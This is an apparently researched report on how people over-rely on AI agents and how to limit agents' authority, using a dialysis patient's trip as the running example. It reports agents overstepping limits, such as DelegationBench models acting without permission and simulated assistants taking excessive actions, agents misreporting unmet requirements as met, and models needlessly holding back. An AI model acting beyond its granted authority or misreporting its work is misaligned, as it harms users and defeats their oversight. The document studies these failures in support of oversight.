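If 20% of people check their bookings when they receive only the itinerary, the researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. The four groups would total 560 people, a little more than twice as many as He and colleagues studied. Varying the stakes and the faults wouldn't require more people, because the researchers could compare the stakes and the faults across all four groups.

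Most of the participants would have to be ordinary travelers, since no ethics committee would let researchers leave a patient without dialysis. A smaller version of the study with patients might be possible if the researchers secretly reserved a real clinic place for each patient whose booking was unconfirmed, and told the patient about it well before the flight if they hadn't checked the booking.

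## Helping users examine a plan

In He and colleagues' study, letting people edit a plan didn't make them better at judging it. Users can only fix faults they have noticed. Researchers have tried to help users notice faults, for example by giving them a reason to consider, a question to answer or an alternative the agent didn't choose.

### Explanations and forced thinking

In experiments with AI advice, explanations have often failed to help people reject wrong answers, and have sometimes made them more confident in the system. People seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Even if the agent explains why it chose a clinic, the patient may not spot a bad reason.

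In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people ignore explanations, fairly sensibly, because checking one can take as much effort as doing the task. When people solved mazes with a simulated AI, explanations reduced over-reliance if they made a wrong answer much easier to spot. By that standard, a paragraph on the merits of the Lisbon clinic is of little use to the patient, because she would still have to contact the clinic to test it. If the agent highlighted the sentence it took for a confirmation in the clinic's email, she could read the email in ten seconds.

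*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or adopt an AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick judgment. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but people tended to dislike the versions that worked best. Both of these studies used single pieces of advice, and a plan has many more places where an error can go unnoticed.

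### Checking an agent's work afterward

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses websites. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The agent's log recorded each action, but participants found it long and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

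In the second study, when the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short written account that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart encourages people to treat a reasonable process as a sign that the answer is right. An itinerary does the same, because every step can make sense even though one clinic never replied.

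In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the evidence in the agent's log. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the linked list and 271 with the ordinary log (effect size −0.65). Overall accuracy was 77% with the list and 73% without it, which is not a meaningful difference in a study of 12 people. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it.

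The green check marks on the list may have caused some of this false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's own report, so a requirement got a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. A check mark beside "Lisbon clinic confirmed" could therefore be worse for the patient than no mark, because she might see it and decide not to phone the clinic.

Another way to shorten the log is to show only the pages that mattered. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, reviewed 96 agent runs and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run affected the answer. Their tool picks out the relevant web pages and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same search terms and filters. A user can then see, for example, that the agent searched the wrong city, and correct the search there. In a trial with 14 people, the tool saved time and effort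 on the tasks they completed correctly, though this doesn't establish that they caught more errors. The tool also missed about 14% of the relevant pages. Even with a perfect copy of the clinic's page, a patient could be misled, because the clinic may have made a mistake or changed its schedule since.

### Questions about the plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive forcing to plans. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step. One group had to say what the AI was assuming in at least one step of each plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions,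 and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the assumptions group and the control group was not. The comparison with the control group is the one that matters to a designer deciding whether to add the assumptions question. Answering both questions didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although people rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone. Overall mental effort was similar in all four groups.

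In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly. But this analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results, and it also reverses which tasks were harder. The statistical model may have been estimating the odds of a wrong judgment instead of a correct one, in which case the assumptions question helped. Until someone settles this, the trial is weak evidence about whether the question helps.

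The question suits the dialysis trip, where the most dangerous assumption might be that an automatic reply counts as a confirmation. In the trial, though, a language model wrote the multiple-choice answers. If an agent fails to identify one of its assumptions, that assumption probably won't be among the options, and the patient will have to think of it herself.

### Paths the agent did not take

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. She checks the price against the website and has the agent buy the tickets. At the door she must pay a surcharge, because the agent assumed that all the children lived in the state. She could have checked every step without finding a mistake, since the price was correct on that assumption. An Agentic Path Map shows the other choices an agent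 could have made and the result each would have led to.

The researchers tested the idea with 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants estimated the answer to a question, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. They then looked at an AI agent's analysis of real data and estimated again. For one question they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen for its extreme result. For another they saw three or nine defensible analyses side by side, with the choices behind each.

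The main measure was the weight people gave to the extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means a person ignored the result, and 1 means she adopted it. Seeing alternatives lowered the weight by 0.28, an effect size of −0.63, very large by the researchers' standard. People's final estimates were also closer to the middle of the range of results (−0.38). They spent 138 seconds longer on the review and rated the task 0.67 points more complex on a nine-point scale. Seeing nine analyses had little advantage over seeing three.

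Only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative when asked what they would try next. This supports displaying alternatives, because most people won't think of them unaided.

The benefit would probably be smaller in everyday use, where an agent's first choice is often middling. Experts had also prepared the alternatives, whereas a real agent would have to find them itself. Participants in the trial faced no consequences for a bad estimate.

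Showing alternatives helps the dialysis patient make choices more than it helps her check facts. If the agent shows her three flights to Lisbon, each with the number of hours between landing and her first treatment, she can easily see the problem with the late one. But she can't learn from any set of alternatives whether the clinic is expecting her.

### Choices the user never made

Users could also watch the agent as it works, but few people enjoy this. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched an agent to catch its mistakes, though it tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. One person who watched said he still missed when the agent finished "all the time." Another, who had no technical background, couldn't follow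 what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." She may have had little evidence that the agent was reliable, and watching it couldn't give her any.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat window. It reads the agent's work as it happens and lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, as well as ideas the user might want to explore. In one example, an agent building an app for shared dinners picks a formula for how many dishes to prepare. This choice appears in the panel as a line of text, which the user can ignore or click to open a card with the code. Sidecar can't change the agent's work itself, so users can ask it questions without triggering any changes.

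Sixteen people at a large technology company then tried Sidecar while making short videos or simple web apps. They spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's browser tab, compared with 35% without Sidecar, and they opened 40% of the suggestions. Six noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. The trial is evidence that Sidecar holds users' attention, though five participants said its novelty was part of the appeal. Pu and colleagues didn't measure over-reliance or count the errors people caught, so the trial doesn't show whether Sidecar improves users' judgment.

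Some suggestions were about things that users had delegated on purpose. One designer saw several about algorithms, which she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where it had got its fonts and spacing. Similarly, the patient will care that the agent told the clinic she could come at any hour, but not which booking site it used.

The timing would also have to change for travel. The typical wait in the trial was just over a minute, but arranging dialysis abroad can take weeks, and patients won't watch a panel for that long. The agent could wait to show the patient the choices it hasn't asked her about until she has a decision to make, such as just before she pays for flights.

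### Help that adapts to trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested help that depends on how much the user trusts the AI. Professional doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients, and the other participants answered 30 school science questions. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, answered again and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

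Their trust affected how they treated the next piece of advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. So whenever trust rose above 8, the AI added a reason that its advice might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% at those moments. A compulsory ten-second pause before the final answer also helped on the science questions. The study also reports a 38% fall in inappropriate reliance, but that came from giving users with low trust reasons to believe the AI, mainly so that they would stop rejecting good advice.

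Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, with 30 people in each group for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. In a further test with a real but small language model, over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. The stakes were low throughout, since participants earned ten cents for each correct answer.

Adapting to a user's trust could easily go wrong with a delegated plan. Ruth would probably give the agent a high rating, so the system would warn her, even though she is going to phone the clinics anyway. Owen would give it a low rating, so the system would offer him reasons to believe the agent, even though he already relies on it too much. The method assumes that people with low trust rely too little, which is often true of advice but not when someone faces a deadline, such as a flight on Friday.

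It also needs information that the patient's agent won't have. Participants in the trial learned the right answer within seconds and could adjust their trust, but the patient may not learn it until she arrives at the clinic. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer people's trust from their previous answers and results, the estimates were poor, so an agent would have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

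### The agent's record on similar tasks

A user could also decide what to examine by looking at how well the agent has done on similar tasks. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes a way to give users this information, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. Gu sorts the requests into 30 types and calculates how often each model wins on each type. When a new request arrives, the system shows the user what type it seems to be, lets her correct this, and recommends the model with the best record on that type. If people often rate the two answers to that type of request as a tie, the system treats the request as risky and may ask a clarifying question or have a second model review the work.

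Gu found that knowing the type of request made it easier to predict which model would win, but didn't test the cues on users. The cues would also be of limited use to the patient, because a win rate doesn't show how often a model is wrong. The best of 20 models at travel questions could still get one dialysis booking in 50 wrong. A tie is ambiguous too, since both answers may have been excellent.

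A more useful cue would be a count of real failures. Suppose the agent reports that when 400 of its dialysis bookings were later checked with the clinics, six were wrong. That 1.5% error rate is ten times the threshold at which she should phone. If the agent displayed the same record as "98.5% reliable", many people would take it as a reason not to phone. A better display would give the number of failures and their usual cause, followed by the recommended check.

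### Whether the effort defeats the purpose

All these methods use up some of the time or effort that delegating saves. Someone who has to compare alternatives, answer questions about assumptions and read cards might reasonably wonder whether planning the trip was worth delegating. If the patient's plan involved 30 choices and she spent an extra 138 seconds on each, as people did with the path maps, she would need another 69 minutes. Sidecar's users didn't mind thinking harder about their own project, but they found it tiring to work out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work.

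The usual reply is to add friction only at steps where an error would be costly. At the earlier rate of $60 an hour, 138 seconds of her time is worth $2.30. Suppose looking at alternatives would reveal one in five of the agent's booking errors, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the agent gets 1% of bookings wrong, the display saves an average of 36 cents per hotel booking, which is less than her time is worth. On a dialysis session she wouldn't otherwise check, it saves about $97 after subtracting the cost of her time.

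These savings disappear if the display makes her feel safe enough to skip the phone call. With the call alone, each session costs an average of $164, counting her time and the remaining risk. With the display alone, it costs about $403. Relying on the display instead of the call could therefore cost her $239 more a session, even though the display catches some errors. This makes the false confidence in the Magentic-UI study more worrying than the extra minutes.

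Some evidence suggests that selective friction works better than constant friction. In *Adjust for Trust*, explanations shown every time generally helped less than explanations shown only when trust was very low or very high, and in some conditions the constant explanations made people's decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see warnings stop reading them closely. But they chose when to show explanations based on the user's trust, while the reply to the objection requires choosing based on how serious an error would be. None of the agent trials described here compared steps where an error would be minor with steps where it would be serious.

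Selecting steps by how serious a mistake would be is also hard, because the agent has to recognize that a harmless-looking step, such as a late flight before an early session, could have serious consequences. A sensible rule would be to start with the commitments that could do serious harm if they failed, and add every step they depend on. For the patient, these include the flights, the train to Porto, the insurer's approval and the hotel where the clinic's car will pick her up, but restaurants and museums can be left out.

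People may also get used to what the agent shows them. Most of these trials lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether someone planning her fifth trip would still read an alternative flight or click past it. That is another reason to ask for her attention only a few times.

### What to show the dialysis patient

None of the studies above tested these methods on people whose health depended on the plan. Participants answered quiz questions, reviewed drafts or built toy apps. The best-supported ways to help the patient are to show her a few alternatives where she has a real decision to make, and the evidence itself where there is a fact to check. The recommendation to phone the clinic comes from the comparison of costs, and an on-screen display can't replace that call.

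| When | What the agent shows | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before it requests any places | Three combinations of clinics and flights, with the time between landing and the first session, and what it has assumed about her | Picks one and corrects the assumptions |
| When a clinic replies | The email, before the agent's reading of it | Says whether it confirms her dates |
| Before any payment she can't get back | Each session marked as "clinic confirmed to you" or "not yet", with the clinic's number | Phones both clinics and marks the sessions herself |
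| After a flight, train or hotel changes | Only the sessions that the change could affect | Asks the clinic about those again |

The second row uses cognitive forcing. If the patient sees "Porto: confirmed" first, she will probably read the email as a confirmation. If she reads the email first, she may notice that it gives no date. She should then see the agent's reading, because the agent may understand Portuguese better than she does. If their readings differ, she knows what to ask about on the phone.

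In the third row, the agent can't by itself mark a session as confirmed. This avoids the problem of the green check marks, because the mark records something she has done. She could still tick the boxes without phoning, but she would at least know that she hadn't phoned.

The agent should show her its full log only if she asks for it. It should leave out any flowchart of its work, any paragraph on why its plan is good, and any overall confidence score, which would combine its confidence about the hotels with its confidence about the dialysis.

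For some users, making a plan easier to check helps more than prompting them to think harder about it. Owen already suspects that a session may be wrong, so he would learn nothing new from a question about assumptions. The agent could help him more by writing a short message in Portuguese to each clinic, listing his dates and asking staff to confirm them directly to him. The same message would help Carla, because she could send it even if she didn't suspect a mistake.

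The two comparisons of clinics and flights would take about five minutes, if they take as long as the path maps did, and the emails would take another minute or two. With an hour of phoning for each clinic, the patient would spend a little over two hours on checks, still much less than the two weekends she hoped to save.

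## Limiting what an agent may do without asking

Evidence about a plan helps the patient only if the agent waits for her to look at it before acting. If the agent pays for the flights and then shows her an email in which the clinic did not confirm, she learns about the problem too late. Limiting what the agent can do before she has looked makes over-reliance less harmful, even if she still trusts the agent too much.

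### Agents that decide when to ask

The simplest arrangement lets the agent judge when to stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and code. Each scenario gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact (such as which Lisbon hotel the user means) or refuse. It should ask for permission when the action is clear and possible but the user should approve it first, as with paying for a non-refundable room.

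Most of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much a mistake would cost, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent either moves an image to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

Three computer science students labeled the scenarios, and Pochampally compared the models with the majority view. The models acted where the students would not (under-intervention) in 20% to 59% of the relevant cases, and held back where the students would act (over-intervention) in 19% to 29%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash each agreed with the students about whether to act in 76% of cases, but Flash-Lite wrongly acted less often (20% against 25%) and wrongly held back more often (29% against 24%). If a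 wrong purchase is a hundred times as bad for the patient as a needless question, she should prefer Flash-Lite.

Even so, Flash-Lite didn't act less often when the stakes were higher in any of the 12 pairs that tested this. Other models did respond to the stakes, and all of them acted less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. These figures are rough because about half of the pairs testing stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

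All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the work themselves. Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission or a fact in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action, but in only 4.2% when it received the same scenarios as tasks to complete with tools. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that nobody mentioned permission in the second. But the second setting is closer to what happens when a patient types "book my trip".

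Models did far better with written rules. When a policy specified whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time. An instruction like "Ask me before you pay for anything non-refundable" is therefore much safer than "use your judgment". But the test cases were short, and Summer Yue's email agent apparently lost her rule when it had to condense a large inbox.

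The patient's answer can also cause a misunderstanding. When a model asked a simple permission question and Pochampally replied with a fixed "yes", the model went ahead 97.5% of the time, but only a third of the time when it asked about timing. If the patient answers "yes" to "Shall I book now or wait for the insurer?", she may think she has a booking while the agent is still waiting.

### Rules written in advance

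*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules beforehand. In August, 113 American adults who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

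One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had let eight actions through, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and accessing private information.

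| | Approved each action | Model screened actions | Wrote rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who wrote rules were the least protected. Their difference from the first group was statistically significant, but their difference from the second was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when the assistant asked.

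The 67% approval rate exaggerates the problem somewhat. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no questions about it, so the rate leaves out the people most likely to refuse. But that can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all excessive actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the first. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, though the result was similar without them.

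Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. All 31 rule writers who received the question let the assistant make a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some people may have wanted the lounge pass. More tellingly, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests to do the kind of thing they had said beforehand the assistant should never do. They had no real money or privacy to lose, so they may be firmer with their own accounts.

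Choosing "ask" instead of "allow" or "never" postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be busy and the agent has a specific offer ready. If the patient already knows her answer, she should give it in advance. But a broad "never" can block useful actions, as it did 11 times in the study. For example, "never send my medical records" would make the trip impossible. She could avoid this by limiting the rule to clinics she hasn't chosen.

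### Undoing, capping and waiting

Mateescu includes spending limits and the power to withdraw permission among the conditions for legitimate delegation. The argument is conceptual and not tested in a trial, but the reliance threshold shows why such limits help. Suppose the agent can spend at most $300 on a purchase without asking, and a wrong purchase would waste all of it. If a check costs $60 and finds 80% of errors, which are then free to fix, it is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than 25% of such purchases wrong. The cap therefore lets the user stop checking small purchases without knowing the agent's error rate precisely. The user also needs a cap on total spending, because the agent could otherwise make ten $290 purchases without asking.

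A spending cap doesn't limit every kind of harm. An email that cancels a dialysis session costs nothing to send, so she also needs a limit on what the agent can tell the clinics.

Limits are most dependable when something outside the agent enforces them. A payment card with a $300 limit will decline a larger purchase even if the agent's instructions have been lost or changed. Software between the agent and its tools can enforce other rules, but it has to identify what each tool does, whereas the card limit only requires comparing two numbers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have.

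Whether the agent can undo an action may depend on what other people do. If it gives up the patient's place at a clinic, another patient may be given it within an hour. No one can take back medical records once a clinic has read them.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This saves effort, but it treats silence as consent, and the patient may be asleep or on a dialysis machine. The agent should not take an action she can't undo unless she approves it.

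A longer wait is useful if she will learn something during it. In the earlier example, waiting for the clinic's answer carried a 2% risk of losing the flights, which doubled the threshold for checking to 0.3%. If the airline will hold the fare for a day for $20, that fee replaces the $60 expected loss, and the threshold falls to 0.2%. The $20 is wasted if nobody contacts the clinic before the hold ends.

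### Widening authority as a record builds

Limits can also loosen as an AI system proves reliable. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The app can choose only from preapproved skin treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For about the next 500, the app prescribes on its own and a physician reviews each case afterward. After that, a physician checks only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample, but ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), citing the company, reports a monthly 10% sample plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. The company says each move to a new stage requires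 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

A hundred patients are enough to expose an app that is often wrong. If each patient provides one comparison, an app that physicians would overrule 10% of the time has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement. If they would overrule it 7% of the time, the chance is 29%. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases, so the first hundred patients mainly test whether the app works as well in live use.

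The numbers are much weaker evidence about rare harm. By the calculation used earlier for bookings, seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients rules out only rates above about 3%, and seeing none in the roughly 600 patients of the first two stages rules out rates above 0.5%. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 55% chance of seeing no such harm among those 600.

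Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription is right. A physician who sees the app's choice first may go along with it, as the analysts in the Anthropic trial did, so a high agreement rate may partly reflect over-reliance. Having some physicians write their own prescription before seeing the app's would help separate independent agreement from deference. Using reviewers with no stake in the result would also help. Fadul, who advises the company, is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot.

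The final stage can miss errors that patients don't notice, such as a cream that does nothing. If the app treated 1,000 patients in a month and made such an error with ten of them, a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten.

These weaknesses are tolerable for acne creams, where most errors do little harm, but would not be for dialysis bookings. A system with a perfect record over 600 patients could still have an error rate more than three times the threshold for phoning a clinic. The state also gives the company a reason to keep looking for errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm that the app's outputs cause.

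Developers of AI agents could copy one feature of an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew drugs in that class on its own, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A good record with one class therefore gives the system no authority over another. By the same logic, an AI travel agent should have separate track records for hotels and clinics, and it should lose some authority after a serious error or a major update.

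The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to such staged designs in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent before the acne pilot began, warning that physicians' review becomes episodic rather than continuous. That is true, but a physician who reviews everything may also stop paying attention.

### Whether asking wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. When an agent keeps asking for approval, users stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Users also lose skill at work they no longer do. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever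 sounds confident, training may reward agents for sounding confident, which could make the problem worse.

The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them is an inference from research on older automation, studies of people using AI, and accounts by programmers who find supervising coding agents tedious. One study found that experienced programmers assumed an agent would follow its plan. Another found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence about whether they could spot a bad booking. The training loop is a hypothesis. To test the main claim, researchers would have to follow people for months and measure whether they catch fewer of an agent's errors over time.

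Yan's results suggest that fatigue isn't the only problem. In a session that lasted about 11 minutes, people who wrote rules answered fewer questions than those who approved every action, but they approved more of the excessive actions. Asking people fewer questions may therefore reduce fatigue without improving their decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorize as they happen. A stronger reply is that users don't need to keep every skill or approve every action. The patient can forget how to arrange dialysis abroad from scratch, as long as she can still phone a clinic and ask which dates it has for her. One call to each clinic per trip will keep her in practice without tiring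 her.

Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, since they recommend limits that save users' attention for decisions that need it. The reply is weaker for someone who approves an agent's actions all day. Mitchell and colleagues propose that such reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. Utah could do the same by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the physicians' queue and making sure none reached a patient.

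The European Union's AI Act makes part of this concern a legal duty. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to override them and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The Act, passed in 2024, set a starting date of August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027 for many systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Travel planning isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duty probably wouldn't cover the patient's agent.

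### Who decides what on the dialysis trip

The patient could divide authority with her agent like this:

| Step | The agent alone | Only with her yes | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding clinics | Searches, and asks who has places on her dates | | Reveals medical details |
| Medical records | Prepares the file | Sends it to the clinic she has chosen in each city | Sends it to any other clinic |
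| Dialysis places | Asks each chosen clinic for a provisional place | Accepts the place | Cancels a session, or keeps places at two clinics for the same dates |
| Insurer's approval | Fills in the form | Submits it | |
| Flights | Finds options and holds a fare | Pays | Pays before both clinics have confirmed to her by phone |
| Hotels and train | Books anything with free cancellation, and spends up to $300 a purchase on the rest | Spends more than that | |
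| Later changes | Moves restaurants and museum visits | Moves a flight, train or hotel | Moves a session |

If all goes well, the agent has to ask her roughly six questions: two about records, two about clinic places, one about the insurer and one about the flights. She is more likely to read six questions than to read one before every action. The "never" column contains decisions she can make now, before the agent presents her with an attractive offer.

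She shouldn't rely on the agent to remember the table. She can give it a card with a $300 limit per purchase and a cap on total spending, and pay for the flights with her own card. If her email service allows it, the agent can draft messages to the clinics and leave her to send those that involve her records or her places.

She should write down one exception before she leaves. If the Lisbon clinic cancels a session during the trip and she can't be reached, the agent may send her records to another clinic and accept a place there without asking. She can give up the place later if she doesn't need it, but if the agent waits, she may not find one in time. The agent should then keep trying to reach her.

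After a few trips without trouble, she can reasonably raise the $300 limit, but her own trips will never be enough to justify loosening the limits on the clinics.
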